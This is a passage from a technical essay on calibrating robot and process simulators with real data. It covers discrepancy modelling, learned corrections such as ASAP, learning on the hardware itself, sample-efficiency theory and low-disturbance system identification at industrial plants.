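Here $x$ is the test condition, such as launch speed, $y(x)$ is the measurement, and $f(x,\xi)$ is the simulator's prediction with parameters $\xi$. The number $\eta$ rescales the prediction, $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise, and $\delta(x)$ is the discrepancy, the error that remains at the chosen parameter values. According to *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015), Kennedy and O'Hagan held that $\delta$ is never zero everywhere, because programmers always simplify.

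Nobody knows the shape of $\delta$ in advance, so the method usually gives it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves. The data then update the parameters and the curve together. The fitted curve corrects the simulator's predictions near the tested conditions, but far from them it returns to its prior average, often zero, and the uncertainty grows.

However, $\delta$ can make up for almost any error in $\xi$. With a friction coefficient of 0.20, a simulated puck launched at 2 m/s slides 1.02 m, and a discrepancy of −25 cm brings it back to the measured 0.77 m. With a coefficient of 0.30 it slides 0.68 m, and a discrepancy of +9 cm gives the same 0.77 m. Parameters can also mask each other's errors, but $\delta$ is a whole curve, which can take a different value at every speed. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019)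 gives the conditions under which the parameters are sure to approach their true physical values as data accumulate. Either there must be no discrepancy, or it must average zero over the test conditions and be independent of the parameters.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that ignoring the discrepancy during calibration can produce biased parameters with too little uncertainty, as happened with the hundred puck slides. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) notes that they used a single example, but the mechanism is general. More data reduce the random error but not the bias.

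Their second conclusion, as Li and Xiong report it, is that recovering the true parameters or predicting reliably outside the tested range requires meaningful information about the discrepancy, as well as a discrepancy term. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) mentions building experts' knowledge into the prior distribution as one way to supply this information. For the puck, this might mean requiring that friction never falls as speed rises, which would rule out some curves but would not separate the two laws in the table.

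Some statisticians avoid the problem by defining the "true" parameter as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality over the tested range. The data can determine this value, and it may be all an engineer needs for predictions within that range. But the value depends on the range. For example, the constant coefficient that best reproduces a single slide is 0.23 at 1 m/s, 0.26 at 2 m/s and 0.41 at 7 m/s.

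### Mirrors at higher temperatures

Li and Xiong tested several of these approaches on mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips. Heat makes the mirrors' thin layers diffuse into one another, which makes the mirrors reflect less light. The simulator has two unknown parameters: the strength of a barrier layer and the sensitivity of diffusion to temperature. It leaves out growing roughness, unevenly deposited films and abrupt structural changes.

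The data were 100 reflectance measurements at annealing temperatures from 250 to 500 degrees. The team calibrated with the measurements up to 400 degrees and predicted the rest. This is a realistic task because experiments at high temperatures are expensive and can damage the samples.

| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
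| Discrepancy that cannot imitate a parameter change | 0.023 | 60% |
| Closest fit over the tested range | 0.113 | 0% |
| Discrepancy split into two parts | 0.028 | 100% |
| The same, with an added residual | 0.011 | 100% |

The second and third methods gave fairly narrow posteriors for the two parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gave almost flat ones, which correctly reflected how little the cooler data determined about the parameters. Its intervals contained nearly all of the hot measurements, while the third method's contained none. An engineer who saw only the posteriors would probably have trusted the narrow ones.

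The last row is Li and Xiong's own method. It writes the difference between reality and the simulator as

$$\delta(x,\xi)=\alpha(x)+\beta(x)^{\top}(\xi-\xi^*)+\|\xi-\xi^*\|^2\,\omega(x,\xi),$$

where $\xi^*$ contains the true parameter values. The curve $\alpha$ is the error that remains when every parameter is right. The other two terms describe the additional error from wrong parameters, first in proportion to the size of the mistake and then in a more flexible way. To separate $\alpha$ from the rest, the analyst has to state its average over chosen parts of the tested range. The default is zero.

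This is also an assumption about the shape of the discrepancy, and it can be wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to recover the puck's low-speed friction of 0.2. A simulator with that value predicts slides that are too long at every speed, so its error cannot average zero. The engineer can specify a different average, but needs some other source of information to know what it is.

In one of the team's simulated tests, the true parameter was 2.5 and the search covered 1.5 to 3.5. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method had a typical error of 0.49 with 11 measurements and 0.54 with 61, so more data did not help. The new method's error was about 0.01 in both cases. But the true value was exactly in the middle of the search range in all the simulated tests, so some of the new method's accuracy may come from a bias towards the centre. The mirror result is better evidence, though it comes from one division of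 one dataset, which the team altered before publication to protect a company's confidential information.

### Learning the missing part

Roboticists often train a neural network to model what the simulator's equations leave out. Where they place the network determines which errors it can correct.

A simulator's form can be wrong in how it models the motors. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes an actuator network for ANYmal, a large four-legged robot. The researchers considered the robot's motors and their software nearly impossible to model accurately, so they trained a network on data from the physical robot to predict the torque a command would produce. The simulator used this network for each of the 12 joints and conventional equations for the body and its contact with the ground. A controller trained in this hybrid simulator beat ANYmal's previous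 speed record by 25 per cent. The record shows that the whole approach worked, but not how much the network contributed.

An actuator network can be trained on little data because it models one joint at a time. Recordings of 40 seconds were enough to train Kovalev and colleagues' motor network. But a network that predicts only torque cannot correct errors in the simulator's model of the floor.

Grounded action transformation changes the action before the simulator receives it. Suppose a command to bend the knee by 10 degrees bends the real knee by only 8, while the simulated knee bends the full 10. The simulator should then receive a command of 8 degrees whenever the policy asks for 10. In general, the method learns where an action would take the real robot and which simulated action would lead to the same place:

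$$\tilde a_t=f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s_t,\;f_{\text{real}}(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The engineer has to learn $f_{\text{real}}$ from real recordings. This is harder for a robot with many joints, because the movement of one joint affects the others.

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) learn the change to the action directly. They wanted the Unitree G1 humanoid to copy jumps, kicks and other athletic movements from videos of people. They first trained policies in an ordinary simulator, ran them on the robot and recorded its movements with motion-capture cameras. When they replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently from the real one.

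The team then trained a correction network $\Delta$ by reinforcement learning. At each step, the program set the simulator to the real robot's recorded state and applied the recorded action plus the network's correction. The network earned a reward when the next simulated state was close to the next recorded one, and paid a penalty for large corrections. The corrected simulator is

$$s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

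If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the correction network learns to weaken the leg commands, so the simulated robot fails the same jump that the real one failed. The team trained the policies further in the corrected simulator, then ran them on the real robot without the network.

Every correction passes through the simulator's physics, so the network cannot move a foot through the floor. This also means it cannot correct an error in the path of the robot's centre of mass while the robot is in the air, because no joint command can change that path.

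Gao and colleagues compared this approach with parameter fitting by using a second simulator in place of reality. They fitted 50 parameters: the robot's centre of mass, its base mass and the gains of its 23 joints. After one second of replayed motion, the average position error was 80.8 mm without calibration, 77.6 mm with the best parameters found and 37.9 mm with the learned change to the actions. The parameter search tried only certain discrete values, which may account for some of the error left after fitting. But fitting reduced the error by only 4 per cent, which suggests that most of the mismatch did not come from these parameters.

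Parameter fitting could even make the trained policy worse. In a test that used another simulator, Genesis, in place of the real world, fitting reduced the policy's tracking error from 140 to 127 mm on easy movements but raised it from 175 to 186 mm on hard ones. The learned correction reduced the error to 125 mm on easy movements and 129 mm on hard ones.

The team could not collect enough data on the real robot to correct all 23 joints, which had required more than 400 recorded clips in simulation tests. The fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage the simulator represented badly, and found that 100 clips were enough.

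With this smaller correction, the average position error in a kick fell from 61 to 50 mm. In a one-legged basketball celebration that the correction network had not been trained on, it fell from 159 to 112 mm. The second improvement suggests that the network had learned something general about the ankles. However, the real-robot comparison covers only two movements, and its baseline was not calibrated with real data, so it does not show how much fitted parameters would have reduced the error on the real robot.

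The amounts of real data differ widely from those in the earlier experiments:

| What the engineers fitted | Real data |
|---|---|
| 5 parameters of a slingshot | One pull lasting 9 seconds |
| Distribution over 26 parameters for opening a drawer | 3 rollouts |
| Neural network for one motor | 40-second runs |
| Correction for 4 ankle joints | 100 clips |
| Correction for 23 joints | More than 400 clips, estimated from simulation |

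The table compares different machines and tasks, so it is only a rough guide, but it fits what happened with the puck. A parameter has the same value in every trial, so one informative trial can be enough to find it. But a correction may differ for every posture and speed, so the engineer needs recordings from all the regions where the policy will use it. Once those regions are covered, more data help little. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulated tests, increasing the dataset from 4,300 to 43,000 samples reduced the final policy's error by only 0.65 per cent.

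Neural Fidelity Calibration, the method behind the Jackal robot's drives on snow, seems to be an exception to the pattern. It can infer both parameters and corrections from two seconds of motion because Yu and Liu severely restrict the corrections. For each group of measurements, such as the robot's velocity, the method infers one constant offset and one noise level, both within bounds that the engineer sets in advance. It also adjusts the terrain map by up to 10 cm. A network learns which corrections go with which behaviour by training on up to a million simulated windows of motion. The engineer's assumptions and the simulations replace most of the real data that would otherwise be needed, but the method cannot correct errors outside the permitted forms.

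In simulated tests with five robots on two kinds of terrain, adding these corrections to the fitted parameters improved the policy's score in all ten cases. On flat ground, the four-legged robot's score rose from 0.33 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the humanoid's from 0.89 to 0.96. But parameters and corrections can compensate for each other's errors, so a fitted friction coefficient may include part of an error from another source.

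### Checks and what they miss

The most common check is to leave some trials out of the fit and test whether the simulator predicts them. This detects overfitting to noise in the calibration data, but not an error that affects all the trials in the same way. For example, the simulator with constant friction would pass this test on any number of further slides at 2 m/s.

Trials outside the fitted range reveal more, but how much more depends on which side of the range they are on. At 1 m/s, the simulator predicts that the puck will slide 19 cm, and the real puck slides 22 cm. With a measurement error of 3 cm, an engineer would need to average ten or more slides to notice the difference. At 3 m/s, the simulator predicts 1.73 m and the puck slides 1.55 m, a difference that is obvious in one trial.

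Engineers can sometimes run this kind of test without new trials, by fitting the simulator to the gentler recordings they already have and using it to predict the most vigorous ones. Li and Xiong did this with temperature. A good result supports the simulator only within the range tested. If the puck began to wobble above 4 m/s, slides at 3 m/s would not reveal it. Testing a wider range brings the trials closer to the final task, but also adds more of that task's cost and danger.

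A short test can also miss differences between simulators. In Gao and colleagues' first comparison, the uncorrected simulator, the one with fitted parameters and the one with corrected actions all had errors of about 20 mm after a quarter of a second. After a full second, the one with corrected actions had about half the error of the other two.

A posterior predictive check uses the calibration trials themselves to look for errors in the simulator's form. The engineer draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates the trial with each, and checks whether the real recording is typical of the results. The check works best on a feature not used in the fit. The simulator matches the puck's stopping distance exactly, but it predicts that the puck stops after 0.77 seconds, while the real puck takes 0.83. An accurate timer would therefore reveal the wrong friction law without a second launch.

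This check can miss anything the chosen feature does not measure. It is also easy to pass with vague predictions. In the mirror study, the 90 per cent intervals from two methods contained every hot measurement, but one method had two and a half times the error of the other.

Implausible fitted values can be a sign that the simulator's form is wrong. BayesSim placed a box's centre of mass outside the box, and the slingshot calibration estimated a lower stiffness for the band that pulled hardest than for the medium one. A value stuck at the edge of the search range is another sign, as is an estimate that changes steadily with the test conditions, as the puck's friction coefficient did, with values of 0.233 and 0.264. But structural errors often leave the parameters looking normal. A friction coefficient of 0.264 is reasonable for a puck on a table, and a flexible discrepancy term can keep a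 parameter within sensible limits by absorbing the error.

Engineers can also keep checking for errors while the robot works. Yu and Liu's detector compares recent motion with normal motion. In simulation, it caught 97 per cent of abnormal two-second windows on flat ground and 80 per cent on rough ground. It raised false alarms in 1 per cent of normal windows on flat ground and up to 7 per cent on rough ground. The real tests could not measure false alarms because the robot had a broken axle in every one. Such a detector needs some motion to examine, so it can only catch an error after the robot has begun to act on the faulty simulator.

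## How much real-world practice calibration saves

Calibration saves real-world practice only if the robot would otherwise need more of it. One alternative to calibration is to skip the simulator and train the robot by trial and error on the hardware. This used to be too slow for complicated robots, but some four-legged robots now learn to walk this way in minutes. Another is to train in an uncalibrated simulator and hope that the policy transfers. The saving over either alternative varies widely by task.

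### Learning on the real robot

PILCO, an early landmark from 2011, learned to swing up a pole on a motor-driven cart and balance it. It started with random pushes and fitted a Gaussian process to the recordings. This model predicted how each push would change the motion, and how uncertain the prediction was. PILCO then searched for a controller that did well in the model, tried it on the real cart, added the new recording to its data and repeated the cycle. According to *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), PILCO needed a total of 17.5 seconds of experience on the real cart. In simulation, it solved the task about 95 per cent of the time after 15 to 20 seconds of experience, a tenth or less of the data that competing methods needed.

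When the developers dropped the model's uncertainty estimates and kept only its best prediction, the success rate fell from 95 per cent to zero. Random pushes rarely bring the pole near upright, so the model's first predictions about what happens there are guesses. If the program treats one arbitrary guess as certain, its search finds no way to improve the controller.

A walking robot is more complicated than a cart and pole, whose state can be described with four numbers, because it has a dozen joints and keeps hitting the ground. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a Unitree A1 robot that started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. It did most of its practice in a world model, a neural network that learned from the robot's own recordings to predict the results of its actions. The same method took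 8 hours to teach an arm to move balls between two bins using camera images. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) got an A1 walking in 20 minutes without any model, including on grass and mulch.

Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, cut the time further by supplying most of the physics. The equation of motion for a legged robot is

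$$M(q)\ddot q+C(q,\dot q)+G(q)=B\tau+\tau^{e},$$

where $q$ contains the positions of the body and joints. The terms on the left describe inertia, the forces that come from rotation, and gravity. The motors contribute $B\tau$, and $\tau^e$ covers everything else, mainly the push of the ground and friction in the joints. The team calculated every term except $\tau^e$ from the robot's known geometry and masses, and trained neural networks to predict that one. After three minutes of real data, a Unitree Go1 walked at 0.98 m/s on hard ground and 0.53 m/s on memory foam.

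More recent work has applied learning on hardware to new robots and tasks. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a small four-legged robot for researchers with little hardware experience. Two very different algorithms each learned to walk on it in about an hour in all five trials, though the simpler one reached only 2 to 4 cm/s. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a robot learning to dribble a ball into a goal scored nine times in 62 minutes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, needed only a few seconds of data because their policies imitated a walking robot. Producing that demonstration requires an existing way to make the robot walk.

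A robot may need no real-world practice for ordinary walking. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a Go1 policy entirely in simulation, and the real robot reached 2.0 m/s without further training. That is twice the speed of the Go1 that learned from three minutes of real data. Calibration therefore saves little practice when a standard robot walks on ordinary ground, but it can still improve accuracy. It cut the loaded Go2's error on a forward jump by about half.

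PILCO, DayDreamer and Levy and colleagues' method all train policies in a model built from real data, as calibration does. They differ from calibration in how much of the model the engineer supplies. Supplying more of the physics should reduce the real data needed, and the drop from an hour to three minutes is consistent with this. But the DayDreamer robot also had to learn to get up, and Smith and colleagues' robot, which used no model, learned faster than DayDreamer's, so the supplied physics may explain only part of the difference.

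### The calibration studies side by side

The table compares calibration experiments whose policies ran on physical robots.

| Task | Unknowns | Real data for calibration | Result | Known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer (Chebotar and colleagues) | 26 | 3 rollouts | 20 of 20 | Models of arm and cabinet; rough guess for every parameter |
| Swinging a peg into a hole (Chebotar and colleagues) | 35 | 6 rollouts | 18 of 20 | Models of robot, rope and peg; rough guesses |
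| Balancing a rod (Memmel and colleagues) | Mass distribution and friction | 1 episode | 6 of 9 | Ready-made pick-and-place motion |
| Shooting a puck (Memmel and colleagues) | 2 kinds of friction | 1 episode | 7 of 10 | Ready-made shot with only the force to choose |
| Firing a slingshot (Kang and colleagues) | 5 | One 9-second pull | Average miss of 7 to 19 cm | Model of an elastic band |
| Pushing a lopsided box (Tiboni and colleagues) | 5 | One 13-second recording | As close as 2 cm to the target | Models of arm and box |
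| Jumping and walking with a load (Sobanbabu and colleagues) | Mass, centre of mass, inertia, motor strength | Hand-designed motions plus about 40 seconds | Error 27 to 63% lower than without calibration | Manufacturer's values; a working walking policy |
| Humanoid kick (Gao and colleagues) | Correction network for 4 joints | 100 clips | Error down from 61 to 50 mm | Model of the whole robot; policies that could already attempt the kick |

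The number of unknown parameters doesn't reliably predict how much real data calibration needs. Chebotar and colleagues adjusted 26 parameters with three rollouts, partly because they only needed a simulator good enough to teach one movement, not accurate values for every parameter. The kick experiment needed the most recordings because its team was fitting a learned correction instead of a few fixed numbers.

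None of these experiments measured how long the same robot would have taken to learn the same task from real-world practice alone. The closest comparison is Yu and Liu's test with the broken axle, where retraining in a calibrated simulator succeeded in 19 of 27 runs and retraining on the real data alone succeeded in 7. But the test doesn't show how many more minutes of driving the second method would have needed to succeed as often as the first.

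For the simplest tasks, calibration may save few trials. In the rod task, the policy only had to choose where along the rod to grip. A robot could also find that point by trying the middle, seeing which way the rod tips and moving the grip towards the heavy side. If the balance point could lie anywhere along 32 cm and the grip has to be within 1 cm of it, halving the range each time takes about four failed attempts. Memmel and colleagues did not compare their method with this kind of adjustment. Calibrating from a designed probe would save perhaps three attempts. It would also let the robot succeed without first dropping the rod, which matters a great deal if a drop would break the object.

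The saving is greater when one calibration serves several tasks. Sobanbabu and colleagues trained policies for jumping, turning and walking after calibrating their robot, while training directly on hardware may have to start again for each new skill. A world model can also be reused, as Wu and colleagues point out, but only for situations like those in its recordings.

Simulation replaces real time with a large amount of computation. Smith and colleagues compare their robot's 20 minutes of real walking with the equivalent of four and a half months of simulated experience used to train an earlier policy for the same model of robot. The simulation provided about 10,000 times as much experience, but a computer produced it in a day.

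### How the error falls as trials accumulate

When the simulator's equations are right, the error in a parameter falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of trials. If a puck aimed using one measured slide typically misses by 6.6 cm, averaging four slides halves the miss and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.66 cm.

The cost of a small error usually falls faster, in proportion to $1/N$. Near the best possible policy, the cost curve is almost flat, so halving the error in a parameter cuts the extra cost to a quarter. The expected extra cost for one trial, which combined the Fisher information $F$ with the task's sensitivity $H$, therefore shrinks after many trials to approximately

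$$\frac{1}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(HF^{-1}\right).$$

If $d$ unknowns have separate effects and the same sensitivity $h$, and each trial gives information $f$ about every unknown, the extra cost is $dh/(2Nf)$. Fifty unknowns then need ten times as many trials as five to keep the extra cost the same. In practice the increase can be much smaller, because parameters that don't affect the task add nothing to the extra cost. It can also be larger if the parameters have similar effects that are hard to tell apart.

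Researchers worked out much of this theory for linear-quadratic control. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the input, plus noise,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

and the cost is a quadratic function of the states and inputs. A system with 12 state variables and 4 inputs has 192 unknown numbers in $A$ and $B$. That sounds like a lot, but each time step gives 12 new measurements. If there were no noise, 16 sufficiently varied steps would determine all 192 numbers. Real systems have noise, so the engineer needs more steps to average it out, but they may all fit in one trial.

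Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024) review the history of this work in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*. Early results bounded how badly a controller could perform on an unknown linear system that had been probed with random inputs. Later methods chose more informative inputs, and other researchers proved lower bounds showing that some linear systems are inherently hard to learn to control.

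Lee and colleagues extend the upper bounds to nonlinear systems, with a result they summarise as

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\frac{\text{hardness of control}\times\text{hardness of identification}}{\text{number of trials}} .$$

The hardness of control is how much an error in the model harms the task, and the hardness of identification is how little even the best available probe reveals. The ALCOI method first uses some of the trials to get a rough estimate of the model's parameters. It then uses this estimate to design a probe that targets the parameters important to the task, estimates them again and chooses the policy that would be best if the new estimate were exact. For models that are linear in their parameters, an earlier lower bound shows that no method of this kind can outperform ALCOI by more than a constant factor and a term that depends on the chosen confidence level.

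ALCOI was tested only in simulation. In one test, a controller had to hold a moving point near one of four hidden sources that pushed it away. A conventional experiment design that minimises $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$ used trials to locate all four sources. ALCOI concentrated on the one near the target and performed better on the control task.

The proof requires the engineer to know the equations except for a fixed list of parameters. The equations must also be smooth, which rules out the sudden jump in force when a foot strikes the floor. The sensors must measure the whole state, the noise must be Gaussian and independent from step to step, and some permitted probe must reveal every parameter. The calculation doesn't penalize exploration, even if it would break a real robot.

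Even when all this holds, the bound applies only after a minimum number of trials, which depends on the system and which Lee and colleagues did not try to make small. The guarantee is also loose. At 95 per cent confidence, it is nearly forty times the average extra cost given by the formula above, partly because it must also cover unlucky cases. The theory explains why extra trials bring diminishing returns, but no one could have used it to predict that three rollouts would be enough for a drawer.

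If the equations have the wrong form, the performance loss stops falling at some level above zero, as it did for the puck with the wrong friction law. Learning the missing function from data can remove this limit, but each additional condition the function depends on multiplies the number of measurements needed. Ten measurements might cover a force that depends only on speed, but if it also depended on load and temperature, the same spacing would take a thousand.

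### What the trial counts leave out

The rod-balancing robot's single episode only had to supply a few missing numbers, because the robot already had a great deal of information. Its simulator contained the laws of rigid-body motion and a model of the arm. Two calibrated depth cameras found the rod by its colour, and the engineers had programmed the motion for picking it up and putting it down. Memmel and colleagues also assume that the real system belongs to a known family of models.

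The fast results on hardware also depend on earlier work. Levy and colleagues gave their robot a generator that produced a basic stepping pattern, and measured the robot's speed with a motion-capture system. Smith and colleagues restricted each joint to a range around a default pose, and found this restriction crucial for learning. After early experiments on the real robot, which the 20 minutes do not include, they replaced the pose they had chosen in simulation with one that led to fewer failures.

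Lupu and colleagues describe this preparation in unusual detail, and most of it came before the reported hour of learning. They chose the simpler algorithm's settings by testing 100 combinations in simulation, with ten runs of each. They designed the leg movements by hand after watching animals and other robots walk, and drove the robot around to measure the normal range of its sensors. The more complex algorithm learned poorly on the hardware until they changed how they scaled its reward. During development, feet wore down, a hip cover broke and leg housings cracked, so the team redesigned the parts.

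PILCO came closer to learning without prior knowledge of the system. For the simulated cart-pole, its developers used only the pole's length, which helped them decide how often the controller should act and how to score distance from the target. They still had to choose the type of controller and define success, and the system was small.

The work to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. An engineer who already has the robot and the simulator only needs to count the additional trials a new task will take. An estimate of how quickly a machine could master an unfamiliar kind of problem must also include the work that went into the simulator, unless the knowledge built into it carries over. In robotics much of it does, because every rod and puck obeys the same laws of motion, which is a large part of why one episode can be enough.

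### How far to trust the published results

If a method succeeds in six of nine attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is 30 to 93 per cent. For seven successes in ten, the interval is 35 to 93 per cent. Such results can show that a method sometimes works, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would work on the next rod or puck.

Published results probably make methods look better than they are, because a team whose policy never works on the robot has less to report. Suppose ten teams each test a method nine times, and the method's true success rate is 40 per cent. Each team has about a 10 per cent chance of getting six or more successes, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one team does. If only such teams publish, readers will see success rates of 67 per cent or more. The size of this bias in robotics is hard to judge, because papers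 seldom report how many tasks or calibrations the team abandoned.

Researchers also tend to choose tasks that suit their methods. Memmel and colleagues say they selected real tasks that depend on accurate parameters. This is a sensible way to test calibration, but it puts a policy without calibration at a disadvantage. In the simulated rod task, the domain randomization policy always gripped the same point. The rod tilted by about 27 degrees with the weight on the left, but only 1 degree with the weight on the right, where the fixed grip happened to work. A walking robot can correct its steps as it goes, so the same comparison on walking would probably show a smaller benefit from calibration.

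Comparing runs of different lengths can exaggerate the difference between methods. In the dribbling experiment, the best method scored nine goals and the next best scored four, but the second method's run stopped after 40 minutes, when the best method had scored only five. Some results also come from a single training run, such as the learning curve for the DayDreamer robot's first hour of walking, which can't show how often the robot would learn as quickly.

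Results also depend on who runs the test and how. Two papers that introduced competitors to PILCO reported very different success rates for it. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) reported 92.5 per cent on a simulated cart-pole, close to the original 95 per cent. *Model-based Policy Search for Partially Measurable Systems* (2021) reported 42 per cent after five trials. The later test took readings twice as often as the original and had its own level of noise, so it does not prove the original figure wrong. But an engineer who applied PILCO to a slightly different cart could not have counted on 95 per cent.

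Testing a policy also uses real trials, often more than calibration does. Chebotar and colleagues calibrated the drawer simulator with three rollouts and tested the final policy with twenty. Lupu and colleagues trained ten policies in simulation and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that had done best in simulation came sixth. Finding the best one took 100 minutes on the robot, longer than one of the team's 80-minute runs of learning from scratch. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy fails less than 5 per cent of the time, an engineer would need 59 test runs in a row without a failure, however few trials calibration took.

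## What small, low-disturbance trials can and cannot show

Some calibration trials disturb a system much more than others, so the burden of calibration depends on more than the number of trials. Process engineers have long had to learn about plants while they are in production. Many plants use model predictive control, in which a computer simulates the process a little way ahead and chooses the inputs with the best predicted result. According to Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023), in *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control*, most of the cost of installing such a controller goes on identifying its model. Engineers commonly run the identification experiments in open loop (without automatic control) and push the plant away from its best operating point, which makes product quality difficult or impossible to maintain.

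Rivera, Lee and colleagues, in *"Plant-Friendly" System Identification*, call a test "plant-friendly" if it is informative but still meets the demands of industrial practice. Meeting those demands generally means keeping the test short and moving the plant only slightly, which conflicts with making the test informative.

### Amplitude and duration

Suppose an engineer moves a valve by an amount $u$ and the flow changes by

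$$y_t=\theta u_t+e_t,$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown response and the noise $e_t$ has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from one sample to the next. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_t u_ty_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}=\theta+\frac{\sum_t u_te_t}{\sum_t u_t^2},$$

and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}$. For a standard error of 0.1, the squared inputs have to add up to 100. The table shows how long this takes with one sample every five seconds.

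| Size of each input | Samples needed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 minutes |
| 0.5 | 400 | 33 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 14 hours |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 58 days |

A trial that disturbs the system a tenth as much must run a hundred times as long to be as informative. *On Optimal Input Design for Feed-forward Control* (2013) finds the same pattern in a more complicated problem, where the required input power rises with the noise and falls as the experiment gets longer.

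Whether the gentler trial costs less depends on how the plant's losses grow with the size of the disturbance. If the loss is proportional to the disturbance, 10,000 inputs of 0.1 cost ten times as much in total as 100 inputs of 1. If it is proportional to the square, the two trials cost the same. But if customers accept any product made with a disturbance below 0.2, the gentler trial spoils no product.

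Systematic errors, which averaging does not remove, matter more when the input is small. If the flow meter always reads 0.05 too high, a constant input of 1 gives an estimate of $\theta$ that is 0.05 too high. With an input of 0.1, the estimate is 0.5 too high. The engineer can cancel this error by alternating between positive and negative inputs. Alternating doesn't help if a worn valve moves 0.05 less than commanded in both directions. The estimate is then 5 per cent too low with inputs of 1 and 50 per cent too low with inputs of 0.1. The plant may also change during a 58-day trial.

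### Buying only the precision the controller needs

Experiment designers usually set a limit on disturbance and look for the most accurate model within it. In *Cheapest open-loop identification for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues instead fix the length of the experiment and the performance the controller has to achieve, then minimise the power of the input.

Their method first calculates, for each frequency, the largest model error that would still let the controller work. It then searches for the weakest input that keeps the uncertainty below that limit at every frequency. In a simulated example with 500 samples, the resulting input was a constant plus four cosine waves. About 97 per cent of its power was in the constant and the slowest wave, at the low frequencies where the controller tolerated the least error. Most of the rest was at one of the plant's two resonances.

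The controller passed the check that followed, but Bombois and colleagues did not compare this input with an ordinary test signal, so the example does not show how much the method reduces disturbance. Like SPI-Active's second stage, the design also relies on an initial estimate of the parameters. In the example, four of the six estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values, and the other two were off by about 5 and 20 per cent. The initial estimate might be worse for a real plant with an outdated model.

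*Least costly identification experiment for control* (2006), by the same group, considers the experiment's length and the loss of performance while it runs as measures of cost, in addition to input power. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025) considers the trade-offs among duration, cost and accuracy.

Most of this theory concerns linear models with a modest number of parameters. Neural networks often need massive amounts of data, but the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) finds that researchers have paid limited attention to designing inputs for them.

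### Eight hours at a working reactor

Kuntz and colleagues recalibrated the controller of a reactor at Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee. For several decades the reactor had used a model fitted to its responses to step changes. The team left the controller running and changed only its setpoints, the target values for the process, so the controller enforced the plant's limits throughout the experiment.

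The experiment used eight pulses of about 30 minutes, one for each combination of high and low setpoints for three variables. A 30-minute rest between pulses let the process settle, so the whole experiment took about eight hours. The team chose pulses that would keep the process within its limits, and checked them against past data to make sure production would not suffer.

During two of the pulses, the temperature never reached its setpoint, because the old model wrongly predicted that it would. The new model did not make this mistake. Its first version fitted the recordings well but predicted spurious wiggles in the step response, which the team attributed to overfitting. They added a penalty for large coefficients, which made the predicted responses smoother.

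The team compared the models by running similar pulses on two days, one with each model. The average tracking cost (roughly the squared temperature error) was 38 per cent lower with the new model, which corresponds to a typical temperature error about 21 per cent smaller. With only one day for each model, some of the difference could have come from changing conditions in the plant. The new controller also estimated disturbances in a new way, so the better reactor model may not account for all of the improvement.

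Some controllers generate the test signal themselves. Larsson, Rojas and colleagues (2015) tested one on an industrial depropanizer, a column that separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons. *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control with excitation (MPC-X)* reports that it produced high-quality models cheaply.

*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems with Output Perturbation Limits* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the engineer set the largest acceptable disturbance. A program adds a small signal to the controller's commands. At each step, it uses the latest fitted model to predict how far the signal will move the plant's output, then picks the most informative value within the limits. In simulation, a standard test signal that switches randomly between two values often moved the output by more than 25 per cent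 of its setpoint. The designed signal produced an equally accurate model with much smaller disturbances.

Tighter limits slowed the learning, as the amplitude calculation suggests. The program also exceeded its limits at first, because it predicted the disturbance with a model it had only begun to fit. An engineer who knows little about a plant therefore cannot be sure that a trial will be gentle.

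### Thresholds, limits and rare events

In the valve example, a smaller input produces a smaller response, which the engineer can still measure with enough repetitions. Some systems do not respond to small inputs. For example, a block that weighs 20 newtons might stay still until a horizontal push exceeds 10 newtons. If the engineer pushes with 8 newtons, static friction pushes back with 8 newtons and the block does not move.

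A million such pushes show only that the threshold is above 8 newtons. Their Fisher information about the coefficient of sliding friction is zero, because the block would have stayed still whatever the coefficient was. A single push of 11 newtons is informative, because the block accelerates at 2.5 m/s² if the coefficient is 0.3 and at 1.5 m/s² if it is 0.4.

Between these two cases are effects that weaken faster than the input. Suppose the response bends slightly at larger inputs, so that

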